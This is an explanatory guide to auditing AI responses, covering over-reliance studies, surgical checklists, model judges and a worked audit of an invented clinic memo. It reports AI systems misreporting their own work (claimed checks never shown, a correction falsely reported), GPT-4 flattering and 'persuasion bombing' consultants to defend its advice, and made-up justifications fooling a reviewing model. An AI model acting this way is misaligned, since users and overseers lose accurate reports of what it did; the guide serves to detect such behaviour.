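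A second group of twelve people checked the agent's work using three kinds of summary. They found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the process and the most with a summary organised around the task's requirements. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. A sensible list of steps can therefore persuade a person to accept a wrong answer, just as a confident closing message can persuade a judge.

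Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it on another twelve people. They report the results as *Hedges' g*, the difference between two averages in units of the standard deviation. Participants found errors faster with the new interface (−0.65 for time), but their accuracy hardly changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were considerably more confident that the agent was right (0.85). With only twelve people, the study could easily have missed a real gain in accuracy. The added confidence is still a concern because someone who feels sure of a wrong answer has no reason to keep checking.

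*Over-reliance* means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong, and it can leave people worse off than if they had worked alone. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues gave Boston Consulting Group staff a business case chosen because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. About 84% of those who worked without AI reached the right recommendation, compared with 60% to 70% of those who used GPT-4. Those given a short training session on using the model did worst.

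Making people think before they see the AI's answer can reduce over-reliance. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs of this kind with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. In one design, participants had to make their own choice before the AI's suggestion appeared. These designs reduced over-reliance more than showing an explanation with the suggestion did, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. A company that chooses its review software by user satisfaction could therefore end up with a less effective version.

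A human reviewer doesn't always improve the result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, analysed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. It therefore makes sense to give people the parts of a review where they know more than the model.

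### What happens when the user objects

A reviewer who challenges a response in the same chat may get persuasive replies. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study of 72 BCG consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's advice while deciding which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers recorded 4,339 prompts and sorted the model's replies by the means of persuasion they used.

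When a consultant questioned the recommendation, GPT-4 typically produced more statistics to support it. Under further pressure, it apologised, flattered the consultant and promised to be transparent, but kept its conclusion. If the questions continued, it combined several kinds of appeal, such as elaborate calculations and descriptions of the exchange as a partnership. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives the number of consultants as 244, so the 72 may be the ones who tried to validate the model's output.

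On his website, Stephen Downes objects that the study used a 2023 model and that its business case may have no correct answer. Current models may behave differently, and if the recommendation was defensible, GPT-4's defense of it had some justification. The tactics alone also don't show how many consultants gave in.

The finding still illustrates why arguing with the model is a poor check. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model stands by 90% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones when a user asks, "Are you sure?" A firm reply is then only 1.06 times as likely when the answer is right as when it is wrong. A model that gives way too easily is no better, because it also abandons right answers. A reply helps only if it contains something new that the user can test, such as a figure with its source. Walsh recommends checking facts outside the chat, and the consultants could have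 done so by recalculating a brand's growth from the company's own accounts.

### What checklists did for surgery

Surgeons have tested checklists on a much larger scale than AI users have. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, studied a 19-item list from the World Health Organization in eight hospitals around the world. At set points in an operation, the team had to confirm aloud details such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and the sponge count. The researchers compared 3,733 patients treated before the hospitals introduced the list with 3,955 treated afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate fell from 11% to 7%.

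Hospitals across Ontario then adopted surgical checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before and after adoption in 101 hospitals, with over 100,000 procedures in each period. After adjustment for differences between patients, the risk of death fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the risk of complications fell from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. The confidence interval for the change in the odds of death ran from a 20% fall to a 3% rise, which is consistent with a modest benefit but not with the near-halving in the earlier study.

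In *The Checklist Conundrum*, the surgeon Lucian Leape (2014) argued that the checklist probably failed in Ontario because staff did not really use it. The province required hospitals to report how often they completed it, and they reported very high rates. But a nurse can tick "antibiotics given" without asking anyone. A ticked box is a stated check, and Leape's point is that a step can protect a patient only if someone performs it.

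Haynes and colleagues recorded whether teams carried out six safety steps. The share of patients who received all six rose from about 34% to 57%. The list evidently changed what teams did, although they still omitted at least one step for more than 40% of patients.

Leape's explanation is plausible, but if every disappointing result can be put down to insincere use, no result could count against checklists. Testing his explanation requires an observer who records whether staff perform the steps, which Ontario's reported completion rates could not show. The eight-hospital study also had no comparison group, so its results may have been partly due to other changes during the same months, or to staff knowing that researchers were watching. Urbach and colleagues accepted that better training or monitoring might produce a larger effect, but their result is still the better guide to what happens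 when an authority orders everyone to use a checklist and counts the forms.

A checklist for AI responses should require a result at every item instead of a tick. A model can write "Sources checked: yes" without opening a page. A specific result, such as "The fee is in section 4 of the schedule, which gives 3% for the first 15 years", is hard to write correctly without looking, and a colleague can confirm it in a minute.

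### A model that reviews checklists

NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, requires authors to complete a checklist about their own papers. They state, for example, whether the paper describes its limitations and gives enough detail for others to repeat the experiments, and they justify each answer. In 2024, the organisers offered authors a language model that compared these answers with the paper and suggested improvements. Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024) report the results in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*.

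Authors volunteered 234 papers. In a survey afterwards, over 70% of respondents found the assistant useful, and 70% said they would revise their paper or their checklist answers. The most common complaints were that the assistant was inaccurate (20 of 52 responses) or too strict (14 of 52). These are volunteers' opinions, so they don't measure how many faults the assistant found or missed.

The researchers also tried to deceive the assistant and found that made-up justifications could improve its assessment of a checklist. Advani found the same weakness in judges of agents. A model that reviews a checklist needs to compare each answer with the paper, and a good justification can pass even when the paper doesn't contain what it describes. The assistant was more useful as a prompt for honest authors than it would have been as a gatekeeper.

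None of this directly shows whether a checklist helps people review AI output. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a similar tool, a requirements-based interface, which made people faster and more confident but not clearly more accurate. Yang and colleagues say nobody has yet tested how their own proposals affect people's decisions. To test a checklist properly, researchers would plant errors in AI responses, give the checklist to a random half of the reviewers, and compare the errors caught, the false alarms and the time taken. If each reviewer looked for one planted error, detecting a rise in the catch rate from 40% to 60% would take about 95 people in each group.

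### Matching the check to the stakes

Whether a check is worth making depends on its cost and on what a mistake would cost. If *p* is the probability that an answer is wrong, *b* the false pass rate and *L* the loss from acting on a wrong answer, then a check prevents an average loss of

*p* × (1 − *b*) × *L*

A check is worthwhile if the average loss it prevents is more than the cost of carrying it out and dealing with false alarms. Suppose an answer about a loan has a 30% chance of being wrong, and acting on a wrong answer would cost the borrower 2,000 euros. An independent recalculation with a false pass rate of 10% prevents an average loss of 540 euros, which easily justifies ten minutes' work. Rereading, with a false pass rate of 95%, prevents an average loss of only 30 euros. If the question is where to have lunch and a bad answer costs 20 euros, then with the same 30% chance of error,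 even a check with a 10% false pass rate would save only 5.40 euros on average, and most people would reasonably skip it.

A model judge can save time by choosing which claims a person checks. Suppose a company receives work reports containing 1,000 claims, of which 200 are unfaithful, and a person needs five minutes to check each claim. Checking all of them would take 83 hours. At the error rates Yang and colleagues measured for their detector, the model would flag about 192 claims, which would take 16 hours to check. If the person judged all of those correctly, they would find 174 of the 200 unfaithful claims, compared with 119 with the open question.

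The detector would still pass 26 unfaithful claims, and some could matter far more than others. In one case that Yang and colleagues describe, an agent miscounted some items in a comparison, but the comparison was still usable. In another, it reported that a set of changes included a correction, but the project had accepted those changes over an hour before the correction existed. Anyone relying on that report would have thought the problem was fixed. A person should check claims like the second one even if the detector passes them. If 50 of the 1,000 claims matter that much, checking them adds at most about four hours.

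A program can do some checks without a person's or a model's judgement. It can add up a column, search a page for a quotation, or look in the database for the customer's refund. Such a check is usually cheaper and more reliable than asking a judge whether the agent sounds right. It can still test the wrong thing, so a person has to decide what it should look for.

| Stakes | Example | What software and models do | What a person does |
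|---|---|---|---|
| Low and easy to reverse | A suggestion for lunch | Nothing extra | Reads the answer |
| Moderate | A sales summary for colleagues | A program recalculates the totals, and a judge compares each claim with the records | Opens the evidence for every flagged claim and for the main conclusion |
| High or hard to reverse | A loan, or a change to a bank's website | The same checks, on every claim | Checks each claim that decides the matter at its source, before seeing the judge's verdict |

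The order in the last row matters because a person who has already read "no problems found" may look less carefully. This is the same idea as making people choose before they see the AI's suggestion. It takes more time, so it makes sense only where a mistake would be serious.

The person also has to decide what counts as a correct result, because a judge model can't apply the user's standards unless someone supplies them. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, users often changed their minds about what counted as correct while the agent worked, and some mistakes didn't matter to them. One participant noticed an error in a list of recipes and thought the list was acceptable anyway.

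Before relying on a judge, an organisation can test it as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich did. The organisation sets the lowest acceptable accuracy in advance, draws a random sample of claims, and has someone label them without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample must include enough wrong claims to measure the false pass rate. If a fifth of claims are wrong, a sample of 50 will contain only about ten wrong ones, too few to show that a judge is reliable, but the organisation can add planted errors. It should repeat the test when it changes the model, the instructions or the kind of work, since a judge that reads software logs well may check loans poorly.

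## What does a complete audit of one response look like?

Universities, professional bodies and AI companies publish checklists for reviewing AI responses. Most of the questions are about the answer, such as whether its facts and sources are right, and few are about whether the model did what the response claims it did.

### What published guidance asks

Microsoft's *Validate Copilot output before you act on it* is typical. It lists four checks for users of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant: whether the response matches its source material, whether someone has confirmed the important facts, what is missing, and whether the response would still hold in other circumstances. The Government of British Columbia's *How to review generative AI outputs* similarly lists names, dates, quotations and links to verify.

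Some university guides also ask about method. A UT Austin guide for users of StatWiseAI, an AI statistics tool, asks which assumptions the AI made, but not whether the AI tested them. The University of Calgary's *Evaluating AI Outputs* includes the question "Is AI actually consulting that source? How do you know?" and warns that a model may write its answer first and look for sources afterwards. It also calls asking "Are you sure?" a great first step, but a firm reply is very weak evidence.

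*AI Prompting for Internal Auditors*, published by the Institute of Internal Auditors in August 2026, similarly advises auditors to verify AI content independently, keep the prompt, and document how they validated the output. Others can then review the auditor's checks, but the guidance includes no test for checks the AI claims to have made. In *AI Output*, a personal post on the website of the Institute's magazine, Hom (2026) opens the cited sources, asks the model for its assumptions, and recalculates important numbers.

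In September 2026, Anthropic reported on interviews with 129 people who had registered for its courses. Of these, 51% described checking Claude's work against something outside the conversation, such as a document, a test or another person. Participants most often named lack of expertise as the obstacle to checking, though Anthropic had expected it to be lack of time. Most participants used AI every day, so their habits are probably better than average.

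Superpowers' *Verification Before Completion*, a set of instructions for coding agents, mainly covers claims of method. For each claim, it lists the evidence required and the evidence that is not enough. For example, when one agent hands work to another, a report of "success" is not enough without a record of the changes.

It makes sense for most guidance to focus on the answer, since claims about method matter mainly for whatever the reader has not confirmed.

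### The checklist

The reviewer asks these twelve questions in order. Questions 5 to 9 each apply to one kind of stated check.

| Question | Pass | Common false pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What does the response claim to have checked? | The list quotes every such statement, including "studies show" and "the data confirm". | The list has only sentences that contain "verified" or "checked". |
| 2. Which of these checks carry the conclusion? | The recommendation would be in doubt without them. | They are the easiest to confirm. |
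| 3. What result would have counted as a failure? | "A second calculation gives a different total." | "The analysis turns out not to be thorough." |
| 4. What evidence is there that the check took place? | A calculation, quoted passage or log entry that the reviewer can inspect | A confident "yes" when the reviewer asks |
| 5. Verified figure: is it right? | A calculation by another route, from the original facts, gives the same figure. | The response's own formula gives the same figure again. |
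| 6. Flagged assumption: does the evidence put it on the safe side of the break-even value? | The whole margin of error is on the safe side. | The response calls it an assumption. |
| 7. Considered objection: does the reply meet the opponents' best evidence? | Opponents would accept the statement of their case, and the reply deals with their evidence. | "However, the benefits outweigh the drawbacks." |
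| 8. Consulted source: does it support the claim? | A passage supports it for the same people and the same comparison. | The source exists and is on the right topic. |
| 9. Reported action: does a record show it? | The log shows the action, the right file or version, and the result. | The log shows plenty of other activity. |
| 10. Would the check have caught the most damaging error? | It finds that error when the reviewer plants it in a copy. | It finds spelling mistakes. |
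| 11. Did the response act on the result? | The conclusion changed, or the response explains why it didn't need to. | A caveat appears in the body but not in the summary. |
| 12. What is the verdict? | One verdict on the check and another on the claim | "Looks good overall" |

Confirming the easiest parts of a response provides little evidence about the difficult parts. Microsoft's *Only believe what you can validate* (2026), a post by one of the company's engineers, discusses specialists who received an AI-written description, over 2,500 words long, of one part of an old computer program. They read the first 10 to 20 lines, found them correct, and concluded that the rest probably was too. But the engineer points out that what is easy to verify is usually also easy for the model to get right.

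*AS 1105*, an auditing standard from the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies, states that asking a company's staff does not provide sufficient evidence by itself. Auditors can also inspect documents, recalculate figures, or independently repeat a procedure. The same rule works for AI responses, since a model's answer to "Did you check this?" is only another statement by the model.

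The reviewer should also record a verdict on each check. The engineer recommends giving specialists a list of the rules the AI extracted from the program and having them confirm or correct each one. This takes no longer than reading the whole description, and it shows exactly what they approved. Microsoft suggests that product designers ask whether two reviewers would score a check the same way. If they wouldn't, the check is probably too vague.

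### A memo to audit

Suppose a clinic manager attaches a spreadsheet of last year's appointments and asks a model whether to replace reminder letters with text messages. The product shows no log. This memo is invented, but it relies on three real studies.

> The clinic should replace its reminder letters with texts from next month. It has 20,000 appointments a year, and patients miss 12% of them. I assumed that texts will reduce this to 8%, which would recover 800 appointments. At £40 each, these are worth £32,000. The service costs £18,000 a year after the saving on postage, so the clinic gains £14,000. I verified the arithmetic.
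>
> I also considered objections. Some patients may not have a mobile phone, but most people now do.
>
> I reviewed three studies. They show that texts increase attendance compared with no reminder, work better when they state the cost of a missed appointment, and work better than letters. I also ran last year's data, which confirm the forecast.

The memo contains five stated checks: the arithmetic, the assumption, the objections, the studies and the data run. The recommendation depends most on the fall from 12% to 8%. It also depends on the claim that texts work better than letters, because the clinic already sends letters. These two points deserve most of the manager's time, but the arithmetic takes only a minute to check, so it can come first.

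### Checking the arithmetic and the assumption

The manager can recalculate the gain from the number of missed appointments. At 12%, patients miss 2,400 appointments a year, and at 8% they miss 1,600. The 800 fewer missed appointments are worth £32,000 at £40 each, which leaves £14,000 after the cost of the service. The memo's figures are right, but it doesn't show a second calculation, so nobody can tell whether the model checked them. The model's check is therefore undetermined, though this hardly matters now that the manager has checked the figures.

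Correct arithmetic doesn't show that the inputs are right. The £40 is also an assumption, although the memo doesn't flag it. With 800 recovered appointments, the service loses money if each is worth less than £22.50. The manager should find out where the £40 comes from.

The memo flags the fall to 8% but doesn't give the break-even value. The service has to recover £18,000/£40 = 450 appointments to pay for itself. That is 2.25% of 20,000, so the share of missed appointments has to fall from 12% to 9.75% or lower. The memo never compares this figure with evidence. The flag is useful to the manager, but it is cosmetic as a check because it could not have failed.

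### Opening the three studies

The memo's first claim about the studies is correct. *The Effectiveness of Mobile-Health Technologies to Improve Health Care Service Delivery Processes* combines the results of eight trials and reports that attendance was 1.06 times as high with text reminders as with no reminder. The source for the second claim also supports it. *Stating Appointment Costs in SMS Reminders Reduces Missed Hospital Appointments* (Hallsworth, Berry and colleagues, 2015) tested different reminder wordings in two randomised trials in the UK.

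The third claim, that texts work better than letters, cites *Effectiveness of mobile-phone short message service (SMS) reminders for ophthalmology outpatient appointments* (Koshy, Car and Majeed, 2008). At a London eye department, patients who received a text missed 11.2% of appointments, compared with 18.1% for patients who received no reminder at all. This difference is larger than the memo's forecast, but it provides no evidence that texts work better than letters, because the study didn't compare the two. The study was also not a randomised trial, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

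The source for the first claim gives the comparison the manager needs in the sentence right after the result the memo uses. In trials comparing texts with other reminders, such as letters and phone calls, attendance was 0.98 times as high with texts (95% interval 0.94 to 1.02). Patients at this clinic keep 88% of their appointments. Even at the favourable end of the interval, texts would raise that only to 89.8%. Each year the clinic would recover about 350 appointments, worth about £14,000, but lose about £4,000 after paying for the service.

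The evidence doesn't support a fall of four points, but it also doesn't prove that the switch would lose money. The trials date from 2013 or earlier, the comparison mixes letters with phone calls, and one clinic can differ from an average.

Without a log, the manager can't tell whether the model opened the studies, but the check is cosmetic in both cases. The model either skipped the check by not opening them or ignored a result that should have changed the recommendation.

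### Patients without mobile phones

Patients without a mobile phone would lose their letters and receive nothing instead, and the memo's reply that most people have a phone doesn't address this. *Behavioural economic interventions to reduce health care appointment non-attendance* reports that mailed reminders increased kept appointments in all five studies that tested them, so these patients would probably miss more appointments without letters. Trials of texts may not detect this problem. Hallsworth and colleagues, for example, included only patients with a valid mobile number.

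Suppose, with invented figures, that a tenth of the appointments are for patients without a mobile phone, and that these patients miss 20% of them instead of 12% once the letters stop. The clinic loses 160 more of these 2,000 appointments. If the forecast is right for everyone else, the clinic recovers 720 appointments, and the net gain of 560 still covers the cost. But if texts reduce missed appointments by three points instead of four, the clinic recovers only 540. The net gain falls to 380, and the clinic loses £2,800 a year.

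An obvious remedy is to keep sending letters to patients who have no mobile number, but the memo doesn't mention it. The memo still recommends replacing all the letters, so the objection had no effect and this check is cosmetic too.

### The data run

The manager should first ask what last year's data could show. The clinic sent only letters last year, so its records can confirm that patients missed 12% of appointments, but not that texts would reduce this to 8%. Even if the model did run the data, that check is cosmetic as support for the forecast, because it could not have failed.

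The check of the 12% figure is undetermined, because the missing log doesn't prove that the model never opened the spreadsheet. The manager can confirm the figure without the model by counting the missed appointments in the spreadsheet.

### The verdict on the memo

| Stated check | Verdict on the check | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| "I have verified the arithmetic." | Undetermined: the memo shows no second calculation. | The arithmetic is right. |
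| "I have assumed that texts will reduce this to 8%." | Cosmetic: flagging the assumption could not have failed. | Unsupported |
| "I also considered objections." | Cosmetic: the objection did not affect the recommendation. | The reply does not answer the objection. |
| "I reviewed three studies." | Cosmetic: the model either didn't read them or ignored a contrary result. | The studies support two of the three claims, but not the one that matters most. |
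| "I ran last year's data, which confirm the forecast." | Cosmetic for the forecast, undetermined for the 12% | The data can't confirm the forecast, but the manager can count last year's missed appointments. |

The manager did not need to plant an error, because the checks the conclusion depended on had already failed simpler tests. Planting one would be worthwhile if the manager planned to use the same model and request for many such memos.

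The clinic should not replace its letters with texts based on this memo. The memo doesn't show that texts would pay for themselves, and one of its own sources suggests they wouldn't. The idea could still be right, and the clinic could test it by sending texts to a random half of the patients who have a mobile number, and letters to everyone else, for six months.

If a tenth of appointments are for patients without a mobile number, each half would have about 4,500 appointments. Suppose patients miss 12% of appointments with letters and 8% with texts. The 95% interval for the fall would run from about 2.8 to 5.2 points if the appointments are independent. The break-even fall also rises to 2.5 points, because the clinic must now recover the 450 appointments from 18,000 instead of 20,000. It is slightly higher once the clinic counts the postage for the remaining letters. A result this good would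 give the clinic a reason to switch.

### The two-minute version

The full audit is too long for everyday questions. Hom uses a quick check for low-stakes internal work, such as a summary of a team discussion, and a careful review for anything that goes to a stakeholder or feeds into a key decision. A quick check could have these steps:

1. **Find the claim that matters most (30 seconds).** Look for the figure or fact that would change what you do if it were wrong.
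2. **Test that claim (one minute).** Recalculate the figure, open the source, or look at the result of the action.
3. **Read the conclusion again (30 seconds).** See whether it goes further than the evidence you have just tested.

The reader ignores every other stated check and treats what it covers as unchecked.

A simple question about a number can expose a mistake. In one case from Yang and colleagues, an agent created four new to-do items and reported that the total had risen from 6 to 14. When the user asked how that could be, the agent counted again and found 10.

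Two minutes would have been enough to find the main fault in the clinic memo. Dividing £18,000 by £40 gives the 450 appointments needed, and the memo gives no evidence for a fall of that size. In that time, the manager would probably not have discovered that the eye department study compared texts with sending no reminder at all. Failing this short audit can be a reason to reject a memo, but passing it is not enough to justify a decision worth thousands of pounds.

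### Asking for evidence instead of reassurance

A request for evidence should produce something the reader can inspect. It should also let the model admit that it did not do something. This wording works for any kind of stated check:

> For each check you mention, show what you did and the result. Include the calculation, the exact passage or the output. If you did not do a check in this session, write "not done".

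The reader can also ask about one kind of check at a time.

| Instead of asking | Ask |
|---|---|
| "Is the arithmetic right?" | "Calculate the yearly gain by a second method, starting from the number of appointments. Show every figure." |
| "Are your assumptions reasonable?" | "For each assumption, give the value at which your recommendation would change and the evidence that the true value is on the safe side. If you have no evidence, write 'no evidence'." |
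| "Did you consider the objections?" | "Make the strongest case against replacing the letters, using the evidence its supporters would use." (in a fresh session) |
| "Are these studies real?" | "For each study, quote the sentence that supports your claim, give its location, and name the two groups that the study compared." |
| "Did you really run the data?" | "Name the file, the number of rows you read, the calculation and its output. If you did not run it, write 'not run'." |

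Published guidance contains similar requests. Anthropic suggests asking Claude to quote the exact passage behind each factual claim and to label claims from its general knowledge as "unsourced", so the reader knows what to check first. In a prompt for extracting payment details from 20 invoices, the IIA requires a reference to the source text for every amount and tells the model to flag any unclear invoice and "not infer or estimate values".

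Haverford College's *Validating AI Output* recommends opening a fresh chat and asking the model to go through a report claim by claim. The model lists the claims it could not substantiate, and the reader can then check them. The suggested prompt also asks the model to correct the report, so the reader should keep the original and examine every change.

The replies can still be wrong. *Evaluating Output in the AI Era*, by librarians at Wake Forest University's ZSR Library, describes students checking the same claim with a ready-made fact-checking prompt. The results were inconsistent between AI tools, and also between students using the same tool. The manager should therefore use the reply to find the passage or the spreadsheet rows, then look at them directly.

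### When to redo the work

The manager can repair a memo if the fault is in one part and the rest does not depend on it. To fix a multiplication error, for example, the manager only has to redo the calculation and recheck the conclusion. If the evidence for the main claim fails, someone has to redo that part of the research. Rewording the memo can't fix it, and the manager should not accept "I have now re-verified the studies" as a repair.

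One fault can also cast doubt on other parts of the response. Under the PCAOB's standard, an auditor who finds conflicting evidence has to resolve the conflict and consider its effect on the rest of the audit. Similarly, an invented source or a made-up data run is a reason to redo all the work of that kind. The standard also warns auditors not to project results from deliberately chosen items onto items they didn't examine, and the same applies to hand-picked claims in a report.

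Starting again also makes sense when checking the response would take as long as doing the work. This can happen early with a short calculation or a small spreadsheet. The manager needs perhaps ten minutes to count last year's missed appointments, and could easily spend longer trying to find out whether the model had counted them.

The manager can keep the clinic memo's arithmetic but should count the missed appointments and, in a fresh session, search again for studies that compare texts with letters. If the manager can't judge the studies, a clinic that has already switched may be able to provide its attendance figures from before and after.
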